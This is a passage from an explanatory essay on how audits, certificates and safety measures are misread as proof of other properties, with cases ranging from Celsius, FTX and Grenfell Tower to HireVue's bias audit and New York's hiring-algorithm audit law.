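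Buyers could also make the opposite mistake with the new reports, taking a SOC 2 report on security as evidence that a system calculates correctly. Even ISACA's professional guide to the reports blurred this distinction by listing processing integrity as part of "the conventional information security triangle". Integrity in that triangle means only protection against tampering, and such protection had not made the subpostmasters' figures correct.

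In 2010 CFO warned that nothing would stop vendors from exaggerating the new reports as they had the old one. Schroeder thought matters would improve much only if businesspeople understood what the names meant.

### Celsius and its security certificate

Celsius was a cryptocurrency lender. Customers gave it their coins in exchange for weekly interest, and it lent or invested the coins to earn more than it paid out. On May 20, 2021, Celsius (2021) announced that it had received ISO/IEC 27001 certification after an external audit. According to the announcement, the certification covered its information security management system for "development and maintenance of its cloud-based platform for curated financial services".

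That scope covers how Celsius protected information while building and running its platform, not the loans and investments it made with customers' coins. The rest of the announcement was less precise. The company said the certificate demonstrated its commitment to "keeping customer assets and data secure", and its co-founder Daniel Leon added that customers trusted it with billions in crypto assets. Customers can still lose assets that are secure from theft if the company lends those assets to a borrower who doesn't repay.

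Celsius stopped all withdrawals on June 12, 2022, and filed for bankruptcy a month later. The court appointed an examiner, whose report, *Final Report of Shoba Pillay, Examiner* (Pillay, 2023), traced the trouble to well before the certificate. From 2018 to June 2022, the interest Celsius owed its customers exceeded its net revenue from their deposits by $1.36 billion. Celsius set its rates to beat competitors, without regard to what it earned.

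Celsius also spent at least $558 million buying its own token, CEL, which pushed up the price, and paid for part of this with customers' bitcoin and ether. Early in 2021 it discovered that it no longer had enough bitcoin or ether to cover what it owed. It made up the difference by spending about $300 million in stablecoins (tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar), which it had acquired using other customers' deposits. This left it short of stablecoins instead. By July 2021, two months after the certification, the stablecoin shortage was more than $1 billion, and by August it was more than $2 billion.

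This account gives no reason to think the ISO auditor did bad work, because ISO 27001 doesn't require a company to own as much as it owes or its borrowers to put up collateral. By June 2021, about a third of Celsius's loans to institutions routinely had no collateral, and Celsius could have processed all of those loans on a well-protected computer system.

One of Celsius's losses involved a security failure, but at another company. In June 2022 a report appeared that Stakehound, which held some of Celsius's coins, had lost the cryptographic keys to 35,000 ether in May 2021, the same month as the certification. Celsius had kept quiet about the loss for a year. The certificate described Celsius's own platform, so a reader who relied on it for assurance about Stakehound would have made the wrong-object error.

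Celsius advertised its security certificate, but the record doesn't show that the company offered it as proof of solvency or that any depositor relied on it. Pillay found that the company's website promoted its security certifications, along with a round-the-clock security center and a team of cybersecurity experts. When Celsius told customers that its lending was low-risk, it relied on other claims, such as that it vetted borrowers carefully and held ample collateral. Many customers told Pillay that they had invested because of false statements about how Celsius would handle their coins. Her summary of their accounts mentions the company's livestreams, tweets and other marketing, but does not single out the certificate.

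Business 2 Community's *Is Celsius Network Safe?*, an undated review that steers readers toward a rival lender, did make this inference in print. It mentions the ISO certificate and the skilled security team, then assures readers that they can trust Celsius to pay out interest. Further down, it says that "you can trust Celsius Network to pay interest" because there had been no hack in more than three years. This is a clear example of the wrong-property error, but the writer had a commercial motive, and a promotional page is poor evidence of what depositors believed.

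A careful depositor could have found more relevant information in Celsius's terms of use, which from March 2020 stated that customers gave up ownership of their coins and might not get them back in a bankruptcy. Alex Mashinsky, the chief executive, was telling customers the opposite in his livestreams. He told Pillay that he had never personally read the terms.

### Counting the assets but not the debts

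In December 2020, Celsius had also publicized an "audit" of $3.31 billion in assets, which it said it was confirming with the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis. An audit of assets seems much closer to a test of solvency than a security certificate does, but solvency also depends on what a company owes. Within months of the announcement, Celsius discovered its shortage of bitcoin and ether.

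Other crypto companies later issued "proof of reserves" reports, in which an outside firm verifies that the company holds certain assets at a given moment. Suppose the firm verifies reserves of 100 but does not examine liabilities, which are 130. The report is accurate even though the company is short by 30. If every customer asks for their money at once, the company can pay about 77 cents on the dollar, or pay the quickest customers in full and leave the rest with nothing.

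The same accurate report is compatible with quite different companies:

| | Reserves verified | Part of reserves borrowed for the count | Owed to customers | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 0 | 90 | +10 |
| Company B | 100 | 0 | 130 | −30 |
| Company C | 100 | 40 | 130 | −70 |

Company C looks like Company B until it returns the 40 it borrowed. A reader who sees only "reserves of 100" can rule out a company with no coins, which has some value in an industry with a history of fraud, but cannot tell the solvent company from the other two.

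On March 8, 2023, investor-protection staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies, warned about these reports. PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) advises "extreme caution" before concluding from such a report that a company can cover what it owes customers. According to the staff, the procedures probably leave out liabilities, customers' legal rights to the assets, and whether the company borrowed the assets for the report. The company could also lend the assets out the next day. The reports provide no assurance about internal controls or governance.

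In one common form of the engagement, the crypto company's management chooses the procedures, and the outside firm carries them out and reports what it found without judging whether they were enough. SAS 70 had the same weakness, since the party under examination also chose what the examiner looked at.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, gave similar advice in *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*. It noted that some companies had presented proof of reserves as equal to audited financial statements or even more "precise". Its staff called this a red flag and gave "GAAP audit" as an example of the language to watch for. GAAP, or generally accepted accounting principles, are the American rules for preparing accounts.

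### FTX's audits

FTX, a crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had used that language about actual audits. Blockworks reported that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, announced on Twitter that the exchange and its American affiliate, FTX.US, had passed a GAAP audit. The firm Prager Metis audited FTX. Armanino audited FTX.US for 2020 and 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Meet the Metaverse Nightclub–Loving Audit Firm That Presided Over FTX’s Financials* (2022).

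Unlike a proof-of-reserves report, an audit of financial statements covers liabilities. Prager Metis gave its opinion that FTX's statements fairly presented its financial position. An investor who took that opinion as evidence that FTX was solvent on the date of the accounts was using the right kind of document.

On the SEC's account, FTX's auditors missed a problem that a financial audit should cover, and the remedy was better auditing. SEC (2024) alleged that the audit firm Prager Metis had falsely claimed to follow auditing standards and, above all, had failed to understand the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. Alameda was at the center of the misappropriation of billions of dollars of customers' assets. Prager Metis agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over the FTX audits without admitting or denying the findings. King & Spalding's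 *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the SEC barred the partner who had led the audits from practicing before it, with the right to apply for reinstatement after two years. That settlement also involved no admission.

John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, described a "complete failure of corporate controls". He pointed out that a company worth billions had kept its books in QuickBooks, a program for small businesses, and approved invoices over the chat service Slack. Armanino defended itself by saying that nobody had hired it to examine internal controls and that private companies do not need such an audit, Business Insider reported. Both firms had written in their reports that they looked at internal control only as far as their audit work required, according to International Business Times. Anyone who took the announcement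 about GAAP as a sign that FTX was well run therefore made the wrong-property error.

Armanino's defense is limited, because an auditor has to understand a business well enough to plan the audit, and records in such disorder should make the auditor trust the figures less. Critics said FTX's bookkeeping should have been a red flag. An audit of accounts gives some indirect evidence about governance, but at FTX that evidence depended on the auditors noticing how disordered the records were.

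The evidence that FTX's audits reached investors is stronger than the evidence that Celsius's certificate did. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Enters Proposed Consent Judgments with Prager Metis to Resolve Separate Actions* (2024), the SEC alleged that FTX had provided the audit reports in connection with an offer of shares. There is no record of what those investors concluded about FTX's management, as opposed to its finances.

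### Asking auditors to speak up

When a client misdescribes an audit, the auditor is usually the first outsider able to recognize it. In *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* (July 2023), Paul Munter, then the SEC's chief accountant, advised an accounting firm that learns of misleading claims about its non-audit work to consider a "noisy withdrawal". The firm would dissociate itself from the client, if necessary through its own public statements, and inform the SEC if that was not enough.

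Munter argued that an investor might reasonably assume an accounting firm would not let a client advertise a proof-of-reserves report as an audit, so a firm that knows about the claim and says nothing lends it credibility. The firm also knows far more than the investor about the work it did. It can easily correct the claim, whereas investors may lose a great deal if it stays quiet. He added that firms could be liable for fraud in some circumstances if they knowingly or recklessly gave a client substantial help in breaking securities law.

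He also suggested that a firm could avoid the quarrel by agreeing in the contract, before starting work, how the client may describe the work, and by restricting misleading use of words such as "audit" or "PCAOB standards". This is easier than a public break and works earlier. NetSuite's case suggests that it might often be enough, since the company withdrew its claims about SAS 70 after a magazine inquired about them.

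However, Munter underestimates how many other clients an accounting firm may lose by publicly contradicting one of them. The firm bears that loss alone, while strangers get the benefit. Mazars, an accounting firm that had reviewed part of the books of the exchange Binance, stopped working for crypto clients after public criticism of the review, according to The Block's *SEC official warns accounting firms about legal liability for crypto 'audits'*. Leaving protects the accounting firm, but it doesn't by itself tell customers what the firm had and hadn't examined.

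The advice also has little force, and Munter's statement creates no legal obligations. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, told senators in February 2023 that her organization faced "statutory limits" in regulating audits of certain crypto companies, according to CoinDesk's *U.S. Senate’s Warren Calls for Crackdown on ‘Sham’ Crypto Audits* (2023). Some firms that produce proof-of-reserves reports are not accountants, so the professional duties Munter relied on do not apply to them.

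## When has a certificate for something else been taken as proof of physical safety?

Celsius's depositors and FTX's investors lost money. Other misread assessments have preceded injuries and deaths, in cases ranging from breast implants to an oil refinery. The misreading contributed much more to the harm in some cases than in others.

### An approved design and an unapproved gel

In 2010 the French authorities established that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued its certifier, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*.

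PIP had appointed TÜV under Directive 93/42, the EU's law on medical devices at the time. The directive let a manufacturer declare that its own implants complied with the law only after an independent company, called a notified body, had assessed the manufacturer. For devices in the highest-risk class, the notified body audited the quality system, examined the product's design and kept the manufacturer under surveillance. Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017) lists these tasks as they appear in the German court's questions to the EU's court. TÜV assessed how PIP ran its factory and what PIP said it would put in an implant, but PIP then used something different.

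A patient or surgeon would naturally have concluded that the implant in the box matched the design on file, especially since PIP could not legally sell the implants without TÜV's assessment.

Schmitt claimed €40,000, according to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the substitution by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that the company was not using an approved silicone. She also argued that unannounced visits and product tests could have exposed PIP, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports.

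Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive required notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. In February 2017, in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the EU court answered that they had no general obligation to do so. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to make sure that the manufacturer met the directive. According to Bristows' *Case analysis*, the EU court gave notified bodies some discretion over how to do their work, as long as they acted with due diligence. The directive did not by itself make them liable to patients, and the court left that question to national law.

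Under that ruling, a diligent notified body with no grounds for suspicion could meet all the directive's requirements without ever opening an implant. A patient who took its certificate as proof of what was inside the implant was therefore making the wrong-property error, though she could hardly have detected it. If TÜV did have grounds for suspicion, it had to investigate, and not doing so would have been bad auditing.

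Courts in France and Germany disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the Commercial Court in Toulon found TÜV liable to PIP's victims whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed that decision in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. German courts sided with TÜV from the start, and the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

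Before the EU ruling, the European Commission had recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits, and had noted that there was no established practice for them. Unannounced audits are a better remedy than warning patients, because a factory that knows when an inspector is coming can hide the wrong silicone, and patients can't prevent that by reading the certificate more carefully.

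### Two garment factories, two different failures

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Ten months earlier, TÜV Rheinland had carried out a "social audit" of one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, which examines how a factory treats its workers. A member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a scheme through which retailers and brands monitor their suppliers, had commissioned the audit. According to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*, factories need such reports to make garments for export.

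Campaigners complained to the German government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, alleging that TÜV's auditors had not checked the state of the building carefully enough. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018), the office ruled out joint responsibility on TÜV's part in its final statement and pointed out that the audit had covered one floor and not the building's supporting structure. This is TÜV's own summary of a finding in its favor, but the point about scope is plausible, since a specialist in working hours has no particular ability to judge whether a column can carry its load. BSCI also treated the structure as outside its audits.

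*More for show than safety*, by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organization in Berlin, rightly asks in reply why TÜV's report described the building's construction quality as good if nobody had asked TÜV to assess the structure. The auditor may only have meant that the place looked well built, but a buyer in Europe could not have known that. The buyer would have seen a favorable statement about construction from a company famous for technical inspections. Leaving the structure out of a social audit was defensible, but the report should then not have commented on it. Because it did, a reader could reasonably take the audit as evidence that the building was sound.

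ECCHR also alleges that the audit missed child labor, discrimination against women, forced overtime and the absence of trade unions, all of which were within its scope. If so, it was a poor social audit, but fixing these failures would not have strengthened the building.

Many buyers may not have sincerely believed that the audits showed the building was sound. ECCHR accuses producers, buyers and retailers of relying on certificates to avoid legal liability. If that is right, they resembled the software buyers who asked for a SAS 70 report so they could tell their executives they had one. The audits also had little influence on the day of the collapse. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before, and factory managers still ordered people back to work.

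Seven months before Rana Plaza, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. The Italian certification company RINA had overseen the inspection, which missed "glaring safety defects", according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion*. Bars on the exits and windows kept the workers from escaping, according to the group's full report.

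SA8000 requires a safe workplace, so a buyer could correctly read the certificate as evidence that workers could escape a fire. A court in Karachi found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. Auditors could not have been expected to foresee arson, but the standard required them to check whether people could leave the building.

The Clean Clothes Campaign presents Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza together as factories that auditors had "declared safe". This makes sense as an indictment of the industry, but it obscures the different measures that would have helped at each site. At Ali Enterprises in Karachi, a competent auditor working to the same standard should have found the barred exits. At Phantom Apparel in Rana Plaza, even a perfect social audit could have left the columns unexamined, since checking them required an engineer.

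After the Rana Plaza collapse, brands and trade unions signed a binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, that made the buildings themselves a subject of inspection. It later grew into an international accord. Chua (2025), in *Bangladesh*, reported that twelve years after the collapse, labor groups feared factory safety was "backsliding into disaster."

### Grenfell Tower and the Class 0 rating

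In June 2017 a fire spread up and around Grenfell Tower, an apartment block in London, and killed 72 people. The BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* describes how contractors had covered the tower in new cladding during a refurbishment completed in 2016. The outer panels, called Reynobond 55 PE, each had a 3 mm sheet of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminum.

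English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The government explained how in a separate guidance document, Approved Document B, but builders could meet the requirement in other ways. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, many people in the construction industry nevertheless treated the guidance as if it were the regulations.

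Class 0 was one rating that the guidance accepted for the outer surface of tall buildings. A product earned it by passing two tests in the British Standard BS 476. Part 7 measures how far flames spread across a surface, and Part 6 measures how much a material adds to a growing fire. Both tests were designed for fires inside a room. Building's *'Class 0' rating was used for external walls until 2018* explains that products with combustible cores could pass because the tests concentrated on the surface.

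According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, Part 6 was developed in the 1960s because materials with the same rating for surface spread of flame sometimes behaved very differently in one-fifth-scale models of a room. The test improved the prediction of fires in rooms, but it did not reproduce a fire climbing the outside of a tower.

An earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, also had 3 mm of polyethylene between two aluminum sheets, and in January 1997 it passed both tests with results good enough for Class 0. So a panel could get the rating even with a core of flammable plastic. A builder who took the rating as proof that the panel was fit for a tall building would have made the wrong-property error, even if nobody had lied.

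The builder would also have been following official guidance. Brian Martin, the government official responsible for fire safety in buildings, told the inquiry he did not think he had "considered" that Class 0 might be an inappropriate way to judge external walls. The rating stayed in the guidance until December 2018, 18 months after the fire.

#### What the manufacturer knew

At Grenfell, though, somebody had lied. The panel on the tower had never earned Class 0, because Arconic, whose French subsidiary made it, had never put the standard version through the two British tests. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2024) describes how it was sold anyway.

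Arconic first relied on tests of other products. In July 2006 its British sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues that the 1997 certificate did not apply to Reynobond 55 PE. He admitted that the company had been supplying certificates for the wrong products to see whether that would keep customers happy. The inquiry found that the certified panel and Reynobond 55 PE had different cores and coatings, so Arconic was inviting customers to make the wrong-object error.

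The panel's shape also affected how it performed in a fire. Fabricators could rivet it flat to a frame, or fold it into a tray called a cassette and hang it on hidden rails. Grenfell's panels were cassettes. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms under the European system. The cassette did far worse, giving off so much heat that the laboratory had to stop the test early.

In January 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, issued a certificate for Reynobond 55 PE stating that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. Arconic had deliberately withheld from the BBA the test result for the cassette version of the panel. Its technical manager, Claude Wehrle, wrote to colleagues in 2010 that the cassette's failure to meet European Class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!".

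The BBA reviewed the certificate in 2011, under a contract that required Arconic to report any new information about the panel immediately. On June 24 the BBA confirmed that the certificate was still valid. Five days later, the French laboratory told Arconic that heat had again forced it to stop a test of the cassette. The cassette was eventually rated Class E, which a Spanish customer described as "close to spontaneous combustion". Arconic did not tell the BBA about the stopped test or the rating.

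Within a week of the laboratory's letter, Wehrle wrote up a meeting with a competitor, noting that the cassettes behaved badly in fire but that Arconic could still work with countries whose regulations were "not as restrictive". On April 23, 2014, Arconic sent the BBA certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, to support the use of its panels on Grenfell Tower. Harley passed it to the main contractor, Rydon, and the architects, Studio E.

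The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the truth about the cassettes. Wehrle and two other employees refused to give evidence, but the inquiry had Wehrle's emails, and the subsidiary's president, Claude Schmidt, accepted that Wehrle had lied to a customer. The Independent reports that Arconic rejects any claim that its subsidiary sold an unsafe product.

If Arconic had told the BBA about the cassette tests, the BBA could hardly have issued the same certificate, and Harley would have had no such document to pass on. That might have prevented this particular sale, but Class 0 would still have been flawed. Another manufacturer could have submitted a polyethylene panel like the one from 1997, reported every result truthfully and sold it for use on a tower.

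In a more relevant test, defined by the standard BS 8414, a laboratory builds a large section of a complete cladding system and sets fire to it. Wehrle acknowledged in 2011 that the cassettes would have great difficulty passing. The guidance let builders choose that test or rely on the cheaper tests of a product's surface.

### The low injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. Managers had treated a low rate of worker injuries as evidence that the refinery was also safe from explosions. The injury rate was a performance measure rather than a certificate, but managers made the same mistake as buyers who take a certificate for one kind of safety as proof of another.

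The refinery was restarting a tower that separates liquids after a maintenance shutdown. For more than three hours, operators pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

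At a refinery, engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that BP had primarily used injury rates to measure process safety.

The American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year, with each worker counted as 2,000 hours:

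rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Suppose a refinery's 2,000 workers put in 4 million hours a year, and 20 of them suffer recordable injuries. The injury rate is 1.0 per 200,000 hours worked. If better boots and stricter driving rules prevent six of those injuries, the rate falls to 0.7. If the pipes also corrode, the rate doesn't change until a leak hurts somebody. Explosions are so rare that a refinery can report low injury rates for years while the chance of one rises.

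The number of times hydrocarbons or other materials escaped from equipment at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million in damage. In May a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. When BP's head of refining and marketing visited that July, the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate.

The injury rate may well have been accurate. The Baker panel found that BP had a relatively effective system for managing personal safety and credited the company with significant improvement. But BP mistakenly took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which the panel said gave it "a false sense of confidence". The panel added that BP was not unusual in this. The panel's terms of reference left the cause of the explosion to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which listed reliance on the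 low injury rate among its main organizational findings, along with cost-cutting and poor maintenance.

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. It focused its national inspection effort on workplaces where they were high, and the board found that this drew attention away from rarer catastrophes. OSHA had visited Texas City several times before the explosion, mostly after deaths, without recognizing the danger. After the explosion, it found 301 violations of the most serious kind, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history.

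BP made a second error of this kind with the drum itself. An environmental assessment of the site had ranked drums like it, which vented to the open air, second on its list. A separate 2003 assessment of the site's 80 biggest accident risks left them out. In this case the environmental assessment had identified the problem, but the people responsible for safety did not act on it.

Better measures alone might not have prevented the disaster, because BP already had a good deal of relevant information. It had learned from three incidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, that injury figures were a poor guide to process risk. In 2003, auditors judged the Texas City plant to be in poor condition. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that the site accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents that year.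 He also warned that process safety was easy to ignore because accidents were infrequent. The injury rate made complacency easier, but managers had evidence of the risk and did too little about it, too late.

The panel recommended that BP track measures that bear directly on process safety, such as leaks and overdue inspections. The panel's own attempt to do so shows that refineries must also count these things in the same way and report them accurately. At the end of 2005, BP's Toledo refinery reported 1,803 overdue checks of pipe thickness, while its Carson refinery reported about 360 overdue piping systems, each containing many points to check, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The panel did not believe the Cherry Point refinery's report that it had almost no overdue inspections of any kind.

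### Who stretched the meaning?

| Case | What the assessment covered | What people concluded | Who stretched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | The factory's quality system and the implant's design | The implants contained approved silicone | EU law, which let the assessment open the market; PIP exploited it |
| Rana Plaza | Working conditions on one floor | The building was sound | Buyers, with help from the auditor's wording |
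| Ali Enterprises | Working conditions, including safety | Workers could escape a fire | Nobody; the auditors missed barred exits |
| Grenfell Tower | How a panel's surface reacts to fire | The cladding suited a tall building | The government's guidance; Arconic also lied about the results |
| Texas City | Injuries to individual workers | BP had the risk of explosions under control | BP's own managers; OSHA relied on similar figures |

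The regulators' part is the most troubling. When a government writes a misreading of a certificate into its rules, the mistake endangers far more people than one buyer's misreading would, because everyone who follows the rules repeats it. Even a cautious buyer who checks the official guidance finds the mistake confirmed. The sellers' fraud caused much of the harm at Grenfell and in the PIP case, but each seller was exploiting a gap between the tests the rules required and the safety they were supposed to ensure.

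Sellers can profit from such a gap without lying, because "good construction quality", "Class 0" and "best ever" all sound like assurances that people are safe. "Class 0" is perhaps the worst of the three, since a layperson can't tell from the term that it concerns a surface.

Warnings to readers would have been unlikely to help the people who were hurt. Schmitt was a patient, the dead at Rana Plaza and Texas City were mostly at work, and Grenfell's residents were at home. They depended on how a regulator, a buyer or a manager interpreted an assessment that most of them had probably never seen.

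## When has an audit of something else been taken as proof of fairness?

Many large employers use software to screen job applications, and the companies that sell it often answer worries about discrimination by pointing to an audit, which applicants rarely see. Some of these audits do examine fairness, so misreadings are harder to spot than the Post Office's use of security standards to defend its accounts. The auditor may have tested a different product from the one that rejected the applicant, or compared men with women but not younger people with older ones.

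### HireVue's audit of one use

HireVue sells software that records job interviews and scores candidates' answers. On January 12, 2021, after critics accused its algorithms of bias, HireVue (2021) announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted ORCAA's conclusion that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

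ORCAA had examined one use of one product, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software ranks candidates by scoring them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. Those at the top advance to an in-person interview, those at the bottom are rejected, and a human reviews the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) says this was "not a comprehensive audit". The firm left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict results a client cares about, such as sales. It also described the audited use as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, whereas HireVue's announcement called it "a representative use case".

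HireVue quoted a sentence from ORCAA's report that begins "The assessments", which in context means the ready-made ones, and replaced "The" with its own name in brackets. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a longer post by its chief data scientist the same day, put the company's name inside the quotation without brackets. Both announcements mentioned that the audit concerned early-career hiring, but anyone who saw only the quoted sentence would have thought it covered everything HireVue sold.

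The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterizing the audit. Zuloaga replied that the company had named the specific use in its press release and made the full report available. She said that HireVue had been open to a broader audit, but ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. She added that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most candidates take.

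Zuloaga's reply is partly convincing. ORCAA confirms that it wanted a "challenging" case because people learn more from hard examples. But a challenging case isn't necessarily representative, and ORCAA had specifically warned that this one might not be. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also notes that readers had to sign a legal agreement before opening the report, so it was less public than Zuloaga suggests.

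The conclusion also rested on limited evidence. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and it read the company's documents. It did not independently analyze HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. Zuloaga said HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. ORCAA also relied on the company's own statement that it had made the promised fixes.

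The audit still did some good. It prompted an analysis showing that HireVue was sending some ethnic groups' answers to human scorers more often than others', mainly because those answers were very short. HireVue confirmed that its software could score short answers and closed the gap.

Some of the people ORCAA interviewed worried that a breach might expose candidates' videos. HireVue pointed to its SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certificate and approval under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. ORCAA accepted these assurances about security because "cybersecurity is not our expertise", and drew no conclusion from them about bias.

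### What New York's law makes auditors calculate

HireVue had chosen to hire an auditor. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent "bias audit" every year for certain automated tools they use in hiring and promotion, and to post a summary online. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

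For software that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The paper cites research that attributes this omission partly to industry lobbying.

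Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and half of each group is 40 or older. The software selects 70 of the younger men, 64 of the younger women, 30 of the older men and 26 of the older women.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Under 40 | 200 | 134 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.42 |

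American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination. In the example, the ratio for women is well above 0.8, and the ratio for older applicants is far below it. But the auditor has to report only the first two rows, along with the figures for race. An employer who concluded that the software treated everyone fairly would be making the wrong-property error, because the criteria did not require the auditor to check age.

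The audit that New York requires covers fewer characteristics than the one HireVue had volunteered for. ORCAA's conclusions in the voluntary audit covered age as well as race, ethnicity and gender. When HireVue (2023) announced audits under the New York rules, it listed race, gender and the combination of the two.

Strictly speaking, a tool can't pass a New York bias audit, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might violate other discrimination laws. Yet some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor still gave tools a pass, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority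 of applicants.

### Fair on average

An audit for racial disparities can also miss them if the auditor pools different jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

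Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to the positions with adverse impact.

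In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains how this can happen. A model that disfavors a group for finance jobs might look balanced on average because it favors the same group for warehouse jobs.

Researchers from Northeastern University had audited pymetrics earlier, and Brookings praised their audit as much more thorough than ORCAA's. The researchers examined source code and seven models, and found that pymetrics constrained those models during training to avoid adverse impact. Their finding is about how pymetrics built the seven models, so it is compatible with the later finding about what happened when millions of people applied.

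New York lets a vendor's auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. Bommasani and colleagues say that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. Treating such an audit as evidence about the employer's own jobs is the wrong-object error, even though the auditor was looking for the right kind of unfairness.

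### Who complies, and who checks

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits posted under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The small number doesn't prove that employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only when software replaces or "substantially assists" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

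Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so the requirement revealed some disparities. But some auditors who lacked real hiring data used test data that had little to do with hiring, including, in at least one case, applicant scores from a random-number generator.

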